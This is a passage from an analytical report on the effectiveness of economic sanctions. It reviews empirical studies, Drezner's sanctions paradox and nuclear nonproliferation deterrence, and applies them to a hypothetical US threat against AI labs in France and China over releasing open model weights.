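These two results are hard to reconcile, because every successful threat also counts as a success in the combined analysis, and salience had no clear effect on imposed sanctions that could cancel out its effect on threats. Until someone resolves this, the sensitivity analysis only weakly supports the advice to keep demands small.

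A sender can also offer something in return for compliance, such as aid or trade concessions. Offers raised the success of threats in most models, though the effect was often insignificant. They had no clear effect once sanctions were in place. Bapat and colleagues suggest that an adequate offer persuades the target before sanctions begin, so the cases that reach sanctions are those where the offer was too small. Comparing only imposed sanctions would therefore make offers look less useful than they are.

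### Coalitions and institutions

More senders can cut off more of a target's trade, but each has a reason to let the others bear the cost. An international institution can help to keep them cooperating, because a member that stops then breaks a public commitment. This would explain why Drury found that cooperation did harm only without an international organisation. It also fits the results of Bapat and colleagues, who found that institutional involvement was robustly associated with success, while simply having more than one sender had no systematic effect.

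Bapat and colleagues, however, cite a 2005 study by Marinov that found no effect of institutional involvement. Institutions may back sanctions mainly when their members already agree and the target has few allies, in which case some of the apparent benefit would come from those cases being easier. A sender also cannot always get institutional backing. China can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, so the United States would have to seek support from a narrower body for sanctions against a Chinese laboratory.

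### Regime type of the target

Whether sanctions work better against democracies is disputed. Voters who suffer under sanctions can remove their leaders, whereas an autocrat can often shift the harm to people with little political influence. Hufbauer has argued that democracies are also more susceptible because their elites care what the rest of the world thinks. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* replies that there is no correlation in the data between democracy in the target country and the success of sanctions.

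Bapat and colleagues found that democratic targets are less likely to concede, the opposite of Hufbauer's finding, though the effect was weakly robust. Of the earlier studies they list, two found that democracies concede more, one found no effect and one found that they concede less. One reason democracies may concede less is that sanctions rally voters behind a government that stands up to foreign pressure.

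Dividing governments into democracies and autocracies may also be too crude. The political scientist Daniel Drezner distinguishes autocracies that have to satisfy a significant civilian constituency from those that do not, according to Cato Unbound's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014). A government that relies on a prosperous technology sector could be more exposed to sanctions than one that relies only on its army, but none of these results measures that difference.

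### Speed and duration

Sudden sanctions can hurt a target before it finds new suppliers, so short campaigns might work better. Demena and van Bergeijk's corrected estimate supports this, but the effect is tiny. If −0.012 is the effect of one extra year in a logit model, ten more years would lower a 34 percent chance of success to about 31 percent.

Even this may not be a causal effect. Sanctions normally end when the target gives in, so success makes a campaign short. Setting a six-month deadline would not by itself make a failing campaign succeed.

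In *Busted Sanctions*, the political scientist Bryan Early studied 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. According to Cato Unbound, he estimated that targets without outside support were most likely to give way four to ten years after the sanctions began, and unlikely to do so after that. This delay is a problem for a government trying to stop model releases, because a laboratory that held out for even four years could publish many generations of models in the meantime. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only about three months after Kimi K3.

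### Targeted and broad measures

"Smart" sanctions target the people who make the decision, for instance by freezing their assets, and spare most of the population. Two earlier studies cited by Bapat and colleagues found that these sanctions work better, and two found no significant difference. In Bapat and colleagues' own analysis, sanctions aimed at leaders, business interests or the military did neither better nor worse than others.

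The type of sanction may matter more than whom it is meant to hurt. Financial sanctions, which Bapat and colleagues define as aid cuts or asset freezes, tended to succeed more often once imposed but less often as threats. A target that expects an asset freeze can move its money first, which might explain some of the difference. Senders that set out to restrict exports to the target also tended to succeed less often, both overall and at the threat stage. All these effects were only weakly robust, but the last is relevant to the Entity List.

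Most of the evidence also predates the strongest American financial measures. The lawyer Eric Lorber, as summarised by Cato Unbound, dates these measures to 2005, when the United States began using other countries' dependence on its financial system to isolate targets. The TIES data used in the sensitivity analysis end in 2000, so they cannot show how well a threat to cut a Chinese laboratory off from dollar payments would work.

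### Sanctions busting

Sanctions create shortages in the target country and push out the sender's firms, so firms in third countries can charge more there. Some countries, which Early calls trade-based sanctions busters, then greatly increase their trade with the target. The target still pays a premium, but buying from a few large partners costs less than looking for new ones worldwide. Other countries help for political reasons and at their own expense, as the Soviet Union did with its aid to Cuba.

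Iran's trade in 2012 illustrates the commercial kind. After the European Union blocked Iran from SWIFT, the network that most banks use for international payments, Iran sold natural gas to Turkey for lira and used the money to buy gold. When direct gold shipments attracted attention, couriers began carrying the gold from Turkey to Dubai in their hand luggage. The United Arab Emirates let each courier bring in up to 50 kilograms per visit. Turkish gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August, and traders in Dubai could easily ship the gold on to Iran.

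Both middlemen were American allies, and Early finds that US allies are far more likely than other countries to bust sanctions through trade. He argues that the alliance can protect their firms, since Washington is reluctant to punish a friendly government. Britain, Canada and Japan, for instance, have all traded extensively with Cuba while it was under American sanctions.

Support from a single trade-based sanctions buster makes American sanctions 30 percent less likely to succeed in a given year, and Washington 7 percent more likely to give up, according to Early's estimates in Cato Unbound. These are relative changes in yearly chances, so their effect builds up over the years. For example, a sender with a 5 percent chance of success each year would have about a 40 percent chance over ten years. With a buster active throughout, the yearly chance would fall to 3.5 percent and the ten-year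 chance to about 30 percent.

Foreign aid to the target affects the chance of outright failure more than the chance that the target gives in. An increase of about $230 million in aid makes success 9 percent less likely that year and outright failure 41 percent more likely. A fall of the same size makes success 9 percent more likely. Cutting off aid could therefore help a sender, though it would also hurt the people who rely on it.

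*Why Black Knights Only Break Sanctions When Traders Join In*, a summary of an article Early published in 2011, reports that "black knights", who help the target for political reasons, did not make sanctions more likely to fail on their own. Black knights and commercial traders together, however, had a strong negative effect on success. Early tracked the timing, amount and motive of the support. Previous researchers, who had found little evidence that outside help matters, had mostly recorded only whether a black knight had supported the target at any point.

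Some of the 30 percent may have other causes. Traders prefer large, profitable markets, and countries with such markets may be better able to resist sanctions anyway. Drury's finding about import dependence also implies a limit on how much third countries can help, because they can replace only what the target used to get from the sender. For an AI laboratory, the nearest equivalent to a trade-based sanctions buster would be a foreign company renting it the computing power it could no longer buy. This would matter a great deal to a laboratory that relied on American chips, but very little to one that already trained on Chinese chips.

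### Why these patterns are weak grounds for prediction

Conditions that seem to favour success often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. The sanctions against the Dominican Republic in the early 1960s are an example. In June 1960 the family of the Dominican dictator, Rafael Trujillo, tried to assassinate the president of Venezuela. The United States pressed the Organization of American States to act, whose members broke diplomatic relations, suspended arms sales and later restricted sales of petroleum, trucks and spare parts. Trujillo was dead within a year, and his relatives soon lost power. The organisation lifted the sanctions in January 1962.

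Drury, drawing on Hufbauer and colleagues, treats the Dominican case as a full success to which the sanctions contributed significantly. Almost every favourable condition was present. The American economy was 596 times as large as the Dominican one, the sanctions cost the Dominican Republic 1.9 percent of its national income a year, an international organisation was involved, and no other country helped the Dominicans resist. Their economy was already in trouble. But the CIA may have been involved in Trujillo's assassination, and an American fleet appeared off the coast when a rival forced out his family. We cannot tell from this case which of these factors mattered, or whether sanctions would have worked without the fleet.

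Confounding of this kind is easier to deal with when there are many cases in which the conditions vary separately, but sanctions researchers have few such cases. Early studied 96 American cases, about a third of which were successes. If a forecaster kept only the cases that matched a new dispute on four yes-or-no conditions, and each condition removed half of the remaining cases, six would be left, with perhaps two successes.

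That is a success rate of 33 percent, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from 4 to 78 percent. If the Dominican Republic were one of the two successes and the forecaster credited the fleet instead of the sanctions, the rate would fall to 17 percent. A regression keeps more of the cases, but it requires assuming that a condition such as institutional backing has much the same effect in very different disputes.

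The patterns are more useful for comparing plans than for calculating a probability of success. Of two possible threats against the same laboratory, the one that would cost it more and leave it fewer alternative suppliers is more likely to work, though nobody can say how much more likely.

| Condition | Effect on the odds of success | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severe or major cost to the target | Raises them | Strongest of the conditions, but with no reliable estimate of size |
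| Heavy prior trade with the sender | Probably raises them once sanctions are in place | Weak to moderate; the two meta-analyses disagree |
| High cost to the sender | No consistent effect | Conflicting results |
| Modest demand | Probably raises them | Moderate at best; the 21-point gap partly reflects changed categories |
| Offer of something in return | Probably raises them for threats | Weak to moderate |
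| Backing from an international institution | Raises them | Fairly strong, though institutions may choose easier cases |
| More senders without an institution | No clear benefit, and possibly harm | Weak |
| Democratic target | Unclear | Conflicting results |
| Longer duration | Lowers them slightly | Weak, because success itself ends sanctions |
| Measures aimed at leaders, business or the military | No consistent effect | Weak, with little evidence after 2000 |
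| Financial measures | Probably raise them once imposed, but lower them for threats | Weak, with little evidence after 2000 |
| A third country that replaces lost trade | Lowers them by about 30 percent in a given year | Moderate, from American cases only |

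## Why do rivals concede less than allies?

Hufbauer and colleagues' 1990 advice to governments included sanctioning friends rather than adversaries, but governments tend to do the opposite. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argued that when two states expect further conflict, that expectation makes the sender quicker to impose sanctions and the target slower to give way. Senders therefore sanction rivals most readily even though allies concede more, a pattern known as the sanctions paradox.

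*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) illustrates the difference with two disputes from the early 1990s. In August 1990 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. The sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, its main trading partners all took part, and the threat of force was plain. Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott told Congress that December that sanctions would get Iraq out of Kuwait, though it could take more than a year. Iraq had given up no territory when an American-led coalition attacked, five months after the sanctions began, and drove it out. That was too soon to test the prediction fairly. However, the sanctions continued for years with new demands, and Drezner finds that Iraq then yielded only when it also faced military threats.

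The other target was Israel. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees to make Israel stop building new settlements in the West Bank and Gaza. Washington acted alone, did not threaten force and imposed much smaller costs than Iraq had suffered. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused, and partly for that reason he lost the election of June 1992. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the American terms in August.

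The two demands were very different, since stopping new construction is easier than giving up a conquered country. The cases show that heavy costs and broad support are not enough for success, but not how much of the difference in outcome came from Israel being an ally.

### How expected conflict changes the bargain

In *A model of economic coercion*, the second chapter of his book, Drezner treats each government as a single rational actor. The target compares what it would lose by conceding with what it would lose in a deadlock, in which the sanctions stay in place and both sides lose trade. Each government also considers its conflict expectations, meaning how much it expects future disputes with the other side.

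A target that expects many disputes with the sender has two extra reasons to refuse. A concession may give the sender something it can use next time, such as a military base or a stake in an important industry. It may also give the target a reputation for yielding, which would invite more demands. The sender also has reasons to press on, because harming a rival partly benefits it and dropping a threat would make it look weak in the next dispute.

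A small calculation shows how these motives work together. The formulas are a simplified illustration of the argument, not Drezner's own equations.

Let T be the cost of sanctions to the target and S the cost to the sender. Let k, between 0 and 1, measure conflict expectations, with the same value for both sides. Each state subtracts k times the other's gain from its own, and so counts k times the other's loss as a gain. If the sanctions go ahead, the sender's payoff is −S + kT and the target's is −T + kS. If the sender drops the matter, both get zero. The sender therefore carries out its threat only if

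kT > S

Now suppose that the target makes a concession that costs it c and is worth c to the sender. The target loses c directly and another kc because the sender has gained, so its payoff is −(1 + k)c. It prefers this to deadlock as long as c is no more than

(T − kS) / (1 + k)

The table applies both formulas to four disputes and sets the results beside Drezner's predictions for similar situations.

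| T | S | k | Does the sender carry out the threat? | Most the target would concede | Drezner's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.3 | Yes, since 3 > 2 | 7.2 | Significant concessions |
| 10 | 2 | 0.8 | Yes, since 8 > 2 | 4.7 | Moderate concessions |
| 10 | 8 | 0.9 | Yes, since 9 > 8 | 1.5 | Minor concessions |
| 10 | 8 | 0.3 | No, since 3 < 8 | None | No attempt at coercion |

When k rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the costs stay the same, the sender's payoff from imposing sanctions rises from 1 to 6, but the most the sender can extract falls by about a third.

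At k = 0.9, the sender is willing to impose sanctions that hurt it almost as much as the target. But the target counts nine-tenths of the sender's loss as its own gain, which offsets 7.2 of the 10 it loses. Heavy losses may show that a sender is serious, but in this calculation they also make a rival less willing to concede. This may be one reason studies find no consistent effect of the sender's costs.

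High conflict expectations also leave less room for compromise. The sender will not settle for less than (kT − S)/(1 + k), because below that it prefers deadlock. If deadlock costs the target 10 and the sender 2, two allies could agree on any concession between 0.8 and 7.2, but two rivals could agree only on one between 3.3 and 4.7. At k = 1 the range shrinks to a single point, and neither side gains anything by settling.

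This is a particular problem for all-or-nothing demands. If the target would lose 6 by withholding a model's weights, an ally would comply and a rival would not. The sender could change the rival's answer by raising the loss that sanctions impose on it from 10 to 12.4, or by offering something worth about 1.3 in return, which would reduce the net concession to 4.7.

Perfect friendship (k = 0) would not help the sender either, because the sender would never carry out a threat that would hurt it at all, and a target that knows this can ignore the threat. The best target for coercion is an ally that expects few further disputes but still believes the threat. One reason an ally might believe it is that a sender may punish an ally to preserve its reputation with other countries, but the calculation leaves this out.

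### The tests

In *Statistical tests*, Drezner (1999) uses the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues had collected to study when senders threaten sanctions and how much targets then concede. He measures the size of each concession instead of classifying every case as a success or failure. He argues that outcomes should be compared with what would have happened without any pressure, rather than with the situation before the dispute, so a limited concession can still be a partial success.

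The 1998 article reports strong statistical support for the model. The book also tests two competing explanations. One is that leaders impose sanctions to satisfy voters who want action. The other is that sanctions work mainly as a warning of stronger measures, such as military force. In the book's tests, domestic pressure did not explain when senders use sanctions, and the warning theory did not explain how much targets concede.

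*Evaluating the evidence*, a later chapter of the same book, reports that military threats on their own had no significant effect on the outcome. This can still be consistent with Pape's eighteen force cases, because many of them involved actual force rather than a threat, and a factor with no clear effect on average can still decide individual cases.

The statistical test shares the weaknesses of the collection it uses. Drezner acknowledges a gap in the collection's coverage of quiet pressure by major powers. This gap matters most here because senders often press their allies in private. If private pressure usually worked, the collection understates how often allies concede. But private threats that failed leave even less evidence than those that changed a policy, so the collection could instead overstate how often allies concede.

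Russia's treatment of its neighbours is a test that does not depend on this collection. Fifteen states emerged from the Soviet Union in December 1991, and *Evaluating the evidence* counts 39 attempts by Russia to use economic pressure on the other fourteen over the next five years. Russia mostly wanted the right to keep military bases, claims on old Soviet assets, membership of treaties, better treatment of ethnic Russians, or ownership stakes in strategic industries. These cases share a sender and involve similar demands, which removes many of the differences that make sanctions cases hard to compare.

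Thirty-nine cases are too few to rely on regression alone, so he added Boolean analysis. This method records each condition as present or absent and identifies combinations that always accompany an outcome. For example, it can show that a military threat matters only against a small and unstable target, which an ordinary regression might miss.

The results fit the paradox. Russia put pressure on its adversaries more often than on its allies and accepted higher costs to do so, but the allies conceded far more. Targets made significant concessions in every case where they had low conflict expectations and Russia made no military threat, and in no other case. That is a strong result, but one miscoded case can overturn it, because Boolean analysis identifies conditions that hold without exception. The cases are also not independent, because Russia made almost three attempts per country on average.

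The same demand could also be much harder for some countries to accept than for others. Joining a Russian-led treaty was probably less of a sacrifice for Belarus, which wanted close ties with Moscow, than it would have been for Estonia. An ally may concede more because it expects little future conflict, or because it already partly agrees with the sender. The Russian cases do not fully separate these explanations.

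President Boris Yeltsin announced economic pressure on Ukraine on national television, while Russia said much less about its pressure on Belarus and Central Asia. This publicity makes disputes between rivals easier for scholars to find, which helps explain why sanctions have such a poor reputation. Publicity may also make sanctions more likely to fail, because a government risks more of its reputation by giving in publicly than by settling in private.

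The book's last test compares American pressure on South Korea in the 1970s with pressure on North Korea in the early 1990s, both over nuclear weapons programmes. By Drezner's account, defying Washington would have hurt the two countries about equally. South Korea gave way to threats of sanctions, but North Korea held out until the United States offered substantial benefits. Drezner argues that North Korea conceded less readily because it expected many more disputes with Washington than South Korea did.

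This comparison deals more directly with what each country stood to lose than the Iraqi and Israeli one does, but it rests on only two cases almost twenty years apart, and much of the record is secret. South Korea also depended on the United States for its defence, so whether the two countries stood to lose equally depends on how one values that protection.

### Later evidence and criticism

A simple comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer groups the 204 entries in the 2007 edition by how well the two sides got on before the sanctions and reports the success rate for each group.

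| Prior relations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cordial | 46% |
| Neutral | 33% |
| Antagonistic | 18% |

Drezner agreed with this in his reply to Hufbauer, calling it one of the main findings of his own book. Hufbauer says that most of the successes against adversaries involved military force or the threat of it, so economic pressure without force succeeded in fewer than 9 percent of cases against adversaries. This is a better historical starting point for a Chinese target than the overall rate of 34 percent, though it still counts partial successes.

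Demena and van Bergeijk's corrected estimate for good prior relations, 0.695, also suggests that sanctions succeed more often when relations are better. If this is the effect of one step on Hufbauer's three-point scale in a logit model, each step doubles the odds of success. The success rate would then rise from 18 percent for antagonistic relations to 31 percent for neutral relations and 47 percent for cordial ones, almost exactly the rates in the table. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because their estimate assumes a study that used Hufbauer's data.

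The gap of 28 percentage points between friends and adversaries also has other possible causes. The paradox itself implies one. If senders sanction allies only when the target would lose much more than they would, the allies in the recorded cases would concede more often partly because they faced heavier losses. In the simplified model, a sender facing a loss of 2 would sanction an ally (k = 0.3) only if the ally would lose more than 6.7, but would sanction a rival (k = 0.8) if the rival would lose more than 2.5.

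Type of government may matter too. Hufbauer reports success rates of 47 percent against democracies and 27 percent against autocracies. American allies are more often democracies than adversaries are, so some of the apparent effect of alliance could come from type of government. But other studies disagree about whether democracies concede more, so the size and even the direction of this bias are uncertain.

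Hufbauer explains the pattern differently. He argues that friendly countries have more to lose from defiance, both diplomatically and economically. Rivals also have reason to avoid depending on each other's trade long before a dispute begins. On this view, a rival resists because it has less to lose from sanctions, even if it cares little about future disputes. If costs explain most of the gap, a rival that sanctions would hurt as much as an ally should concede about as much, whereas if expectations of future conflict explain it, the rival would still concede less.

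Comparisons of sanctions by the countries' prior relations do not show whether expecting future conflict itself makes rivals concede less, because costs and demands may also differ between the cases. Drezner's Russian and Korean comparisons come closer to holding these equal, and they suggest that it does. They are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Nobody can observe how many disputes a government expects, so Drezner uses alignment as a substitute, since adversaries generally expect more clashes than allies do. He acknowledges that this works well for formal allies and long-standing rivals but poorly for countries in between. A researcher who already knows the outcome might classify a stubborn target as a rival and a compliant one as a friend, which would make the theory look better than it is. Researchers could reduce this risk by using only information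 from before the dispute, such as alliance treaties and the number of recent crises.

His model also treats conflict expectations as fixed from the start of a dispute. But sanctions may themselves make a target expect more conflict with the sender. An ally that faces repeated demands could begin to bargain like a rival, so a sender cannot assume that its early successes will continue.

Drezner's theory treats each government as a single actor, which fits poorly with his own example of Israel. Shamir refused and Rabin accepted, though both faced the same ally, demand and offer of loan guarantees. Drezner answers that domestic politics can make concessions more or less likely. Economic pain may make a weak government yield, or make it depend more on hardliners who oppose any concession. These effects could cancel out across many cases while still deciding some of them. That is a reasonable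 defence of a general theory, but it is less useful for forecasting a single dispute.

Most of the cases in the statistical test also come from the Cold War, when the leading rivals traded relatively little. China is a rival of the United States and also a major trading partner, a combination with few precedents in the data.

### An ally and a rival as releasers

To see how the paradox would apply to open weights, suppose that Mistral in France and Moonshot in China each planned to publish equally capable frontier models, and that the United States demanded that both governments stop the releases.

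With France, the main doubt would be whether the United States would carry out its threat. Sanctions would damage relations with an ally, and Jentleson says such damage can turn a sanctions policy into a net loss. If French losses were 10 and k were 0.3, the United States would act only if its own losses were below 3, and European retaliation could easily push them above that. But if France did believe the threat, it would have relatively little reason to fear that complying would weaken it in later disputes.

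Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed other governments that they could lose access to American AI. France might now see a strong open model of its own as protection against another such order. It would then lose more by withholding the weights, and because it would expect more conflict with Washington, it would be more reluctant to concede.

A threat against China would be more believable. At k = 0.8, Washington would accept losses of up to 8 to impose losses of 10, although Chinese retaliation could raise its costs beyond that. The concession would probably be smaller, because by stopping Moonshot, Beijing would lose foreign users to American companies and show that threats could change its technology policy. Beijing might accept a delay, or ask Moonshot to publish a smaller model and keep the largest one private, but neither would satisfy a demand to end frontier releases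 permanently.

China's own interest in controlling its most capable models could make agreement easier, because Beijing would give up little by withholding weights it already wanted to keep private. But an open American threat would make the same restriction look like surrender and hurt Beijing's reputation. Washington would have a better chance with a private request that let Beijing present the restriction as its own policy.

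## Can the threat of sanctions deter an act before it happens?

Most sanctions research can't answer this question because it covers what targets did after a government had restricted trade or aid. A government that wants to keep weights off the internet needs the publisher to decide against release earlier, when it hears the threat or before anyone has made one.

Successful threats are easy to overlook because no sanctions follow. Suppose a sender threatens 100 targets and 40 give way. It sanctions the other 60, and 15 of those give way later. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will find 15 successes in 60 cases, or 25 percent, but the sender got what it wanted from 55 of the 100 targets. This bias is called the selection effect. Targets that are likely to yield often do so when threatened, so sanctions are mostly imposed on targets that are less likely to yield.

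Missing cases can also make the sender look more successful than it was. Suppose it considered threatening another 50 targets but didn't, because it rightly expected them all to refuse. Counting those cases, it would have got its way in 55 of 150 disputes, or 37 percent, rather than 55 of 100.

### Evidence from American threats

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) explains why most successes should come before sanctions begin. The sender makes a threat, the target complies or refuses, and if the target refuses, the sender either imposes sanctions or backs down. Both sides lose trade under sanctions, so both would do better to reach the same settlement without them. If each side knew how much the other would endure, and they could split the disputed issue in any proportion, the sender would make only threats that worked and would never have to impose sanctions.

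Drezner draws on James Fearon's work on the causes of war for three possible reasons why sanctions happen anyway. The target may misjudge the sender's determination, since both sides have reason to bluff. One side may not trust the other to keep a bargain, or the issue may be impossible to divide. All three could apply to a dispute over model weights.

Testing this argument requires a list of threats, including those that never led to sanctions. The 1990 collection by Hufbauer and colleagues has 116 cases, but in only five did the threat never lead to sanctions, and four of those were complete successes. Governments often keep such disputes secret, so Drezner used American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, where official procedures make most threats explicit. He counted a concession as significant only if the target kept its promises.

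| Subject of the dispute | Significant concessions when the case ended at the threat | Significant concessions when the United States imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The 67 percent figure leaves out the 60 cases in which the United States went on to impose sanctions, so it doesn't measure how often threats work. If a threat came first in all 60, then 90 of 195 threats, or 46 percent, won a significant concession before sanctions began. That is only slightly better than the 42 percent for imposed sanctions.

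The timing of the successes is better evidence for the selection effect. Of the 115 significant concessions, 90 came without any sanctions, so a study of imposed sanctions alone would have left out 78 percent of them and put the success rate at 42 percent instead of 59. Even some of the 25 later successes were close to being successful threats. In many of the environmental disputes, the target changed its behaviour within days of the sanctions, once it realised that Washington was not bluffing.

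These disputes involved matters such as tariffs and fishing methods, and the United States was the sender in all of them. Drezner accepts that sanctions may succeed less often in security disputes, but he expects most of the successes there to come at the threat stage too. He gives the example of the American threat in 2001 to withdraw aid from Yugoslavia, which he credits with the arrest of its former president, Slobodan Milosevic.

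His own model gives less reason for optimism about Chinese weights, since both sides would strongly expect future conflict and a demand to stop frontier releases permanently would be hard to settle by compromise.

### What makes a threat work

TIES, the dataset that Bapat and colleagues used, records threats in every kind of dispute. Of their 842 cases, 664 began with a threat, and in half of those the sender never imposed sanctions. In the other 178, the sender imposed sanctions without a threat, so the target had no chance to give way first.

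A later release has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, about half of them over trade. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) reports a success rate of 27 percent under a strict definition and 40 percent if negotiated settlements count. The 34 percent from Hufbauer and colleagues, whose collection contains few threats, falls between these rates. Adding threats need not raise the overall rate by much, because they include bluffs that the target ignored as well as threats that worked without sanctions being imposed. The two collections also define success differently, so comparing them cannot show how large the selection effect is.

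Researchers have proposed three explanations for why some threats of sanctions succeed. The coercive explanation is that the target wants to avoid the economic loss. The informational explanation is that the target learns from the threat how determined the sender is. The third is that the target knows leaders will lose political support at home if they back down from a public threat, especially in a democracy.

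Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013), in *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats*, compared whether sanction threats work by coercing the target or by revealing the sender's resolve. They found robust support for coercion, since targets that depended more on the sender conceded more, and no evidence that threats work by revealing resolve.

Walentek and colleagues tested all three explanations. They used news coverage of each threat to measure the expected loss, and how democratic the sender was to measure its political risk. To test the information explanation, they assumed that governments with close diplomatic ties can judge each other's intentions better. They measured closeness by the number of steps between the two countries in the worldwide network of alliances. Direct allies are one step apart, and countries linked only by a shared ally are two steps apart.

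They too found that threats succeed more often when the target expects heavier losses. The expected loss did not change how effective threats were compared with imposed sanctions, but closer ties and a more democratic sender made threats relatively more effective.

The two teams therefore agree about costs and disagree about information, but they tested slightly different ideas. Whang and colleagues asked whether a threat conveys useful information. The alliance measure instead indicates how well the two governments probably understood each other already. It also overlaps with conflict expectations, so some of the apparent effect of information may come from friendlier relations. Threats can also gain relative to imposed sanctions without becoming more effective, if imposed sanctions do worse.

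The cost to the target is the safest guide to whether a threat over model weights would work. The sender's record may also matter. Walentek and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Timothy Peterson, which found that targets concede less to senders that have often failed to carry out their threats.

### Nuclear weapons and the deterrence record

TIES covers attempts to make a country change its policies, so it mostly measures compellence. Deterrence is harder to study. If a government drops a plan because it expects sanctions, there may be no threat or dispute to record. Nuclear proliferation is one of the few areas where a researcher has tried to count such cases.

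Congress passed two laws that made the penalties for seeking nuclear weapons more predictable. The Symington Amendment of 1976 and the Glenn Amendment of 1977 provided for ending American economic and military aid to countries that traded in equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel without full international safeguards. Both processes can produce material for weapons. A president could still waive the penalties, but a government considering a weapons programme now knew that it risked losing this aid.

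In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that this threat worked mainly on countries that never started a nuclear weapons programme. He combined data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He mainly asked whether dependence on the United States made a country less likely to pursue the bomb, and whether that changed once the threat became credible. *Stopping the Bomb* (Miller 2018) measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country.

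Nicholas Miller found that countries more dependent on the United States have been less likely to seek nuclear weapons since the late 1970s. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), concludes that deterrence by sanctions largely accounts for the fall in the number of new nuclear weapons programmes. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so between then and 2014.

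Once a programme was under way, sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases, or 14 percent, according to a roundtable on Miller's book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures included sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and on North Korea from 2002.

Another invented example shows how deterrence can succeed while imposed sanctions mostly fail. Suppose 50 governments want a bomb. Thirty depend on the United States and give up the idea because they expect sanctions. The other 20 start programmes, and sanctions stop three of them. The recorded success rate is 15 percent, but sanctions and the threat of them stopped 33 of the 50 governments.

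This would explain why the countries that kept pursuing nuclear weapons were poor targets for American pressure. Miller describes them as insulated, inward-looking regimes. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea had little American trade or aid to lose, and no American troops protected them. The United States could still surprise such a government by getting many other countries to join its sanctions. Miller attributes the concessions by Iraq, and for a time by Iran, partly to sanctions doing more damage than the two governments had expected.

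People can defend almost any failed policy by claiming unseen successes. Miller's version of this argument is testable because it predicts which countries should hold back and from when. If American pressure had little effect, dependent countries would have had no obvious reason to become more cautious in the late 1970s.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan

South Korea and Taiwan show what American pressure could do to a government that relied on the United States for protection against a hostile neighbour. Both had started weapons programmes before Congress passed the laws, and Miller argues that neither had expected sanctions.

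Early in 1976, South Korea gave in to American and Canadian pressure and cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant that could have supplied plutonium for a bomb. The first of the two laws took effect a few months later, so the decision shows the force of a direct threat from a protector but cannot show the effect of the laws.

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Under American pressure in 1976 and 1977, it agreed to end its reprocessing work. It later resumed weapons research, and Washington had to intervene again in 1988 after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States. Even though Taiwan was very dependent on the United States, Washington had to keep monitoring it and be ready to repeat the threat.

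Strictly speaking, these were cases of compellence, because both governments had already started. The pure deterrence successes in Miller's argument are countries that never started, so it is hard to name one and prove that sanctions were the reason.

Pakistan started its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India. The United States imposed sanctions in 1977 and 1978, and again in 1979 over uranium enrichment. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet forces, so it gave nonproliferation a lower priority and resumed large-scale aid. Pakistan continued its programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

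The threat failed partly because Washington wanted something else from Pakistan more. Andrew Coe, a reviewer in the roundtable, similarly argues that Pakistan had little reason to give up the bomb in return for American aid it expected to receive anyway. A law can make sanctions more likely, but a later government can still decide that another interest matters more.

Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* is more sceptical about American influence. It reviews attempts to dissuade countries, including South Korea and Pakistan, from making nuclear fuel, and concludes that the record does not justify optimism. Its cases all date from 1972 to 1980, so they offer little evidence about governments deterred later, but they do show how unreliable American pressure was before the threat of sanctions was well established.

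More recent evidence is mixed. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the United States has not had to sanction the government of an international partner for pursuing nuclear weapons since the tests by India and Pakistan in 1998. But it also reports active discussion in South Korea about acquiring nuclear weapons. A threat that worked in 1976 may not be enough if a government feels less safe or trusts American protection less.

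Deterrence also depends on what a government can gain by stopping. Miller (2019) recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful once a country agrees to a deal, and giving nonproliferation priority over other disputes with that country. A government that expects to stay under sanctions for other reasons gains little by giving up its programme.

### Other explanations for nuclear restraint

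Several other changes came at about the same time as the American laws. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in the roundtable, suggests that the treaty could have caused some of the change Miller dates to 1976. Miller accounted for whether each country had ratified it, and dependence had a similar effect either way. But the treaty may also have influenced countries that had not joined, perhaps by making sanctions easier to justify. The periods after 1970 and after 1976 overlap so much that a statistical model can't easily separate them.

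Nuclear technology also became harder to buy in the mid-1970s, when the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. Julia Macdonald, a third reviewer, says this makes it hard to isolate the effect of American policy. A government might have wanted a bomb and been willing to accept sanctions, but found no one to sell it a reprocessing plant. South Korea's decision involved both the threat of sanctions and limits on supply, since France was the seller.

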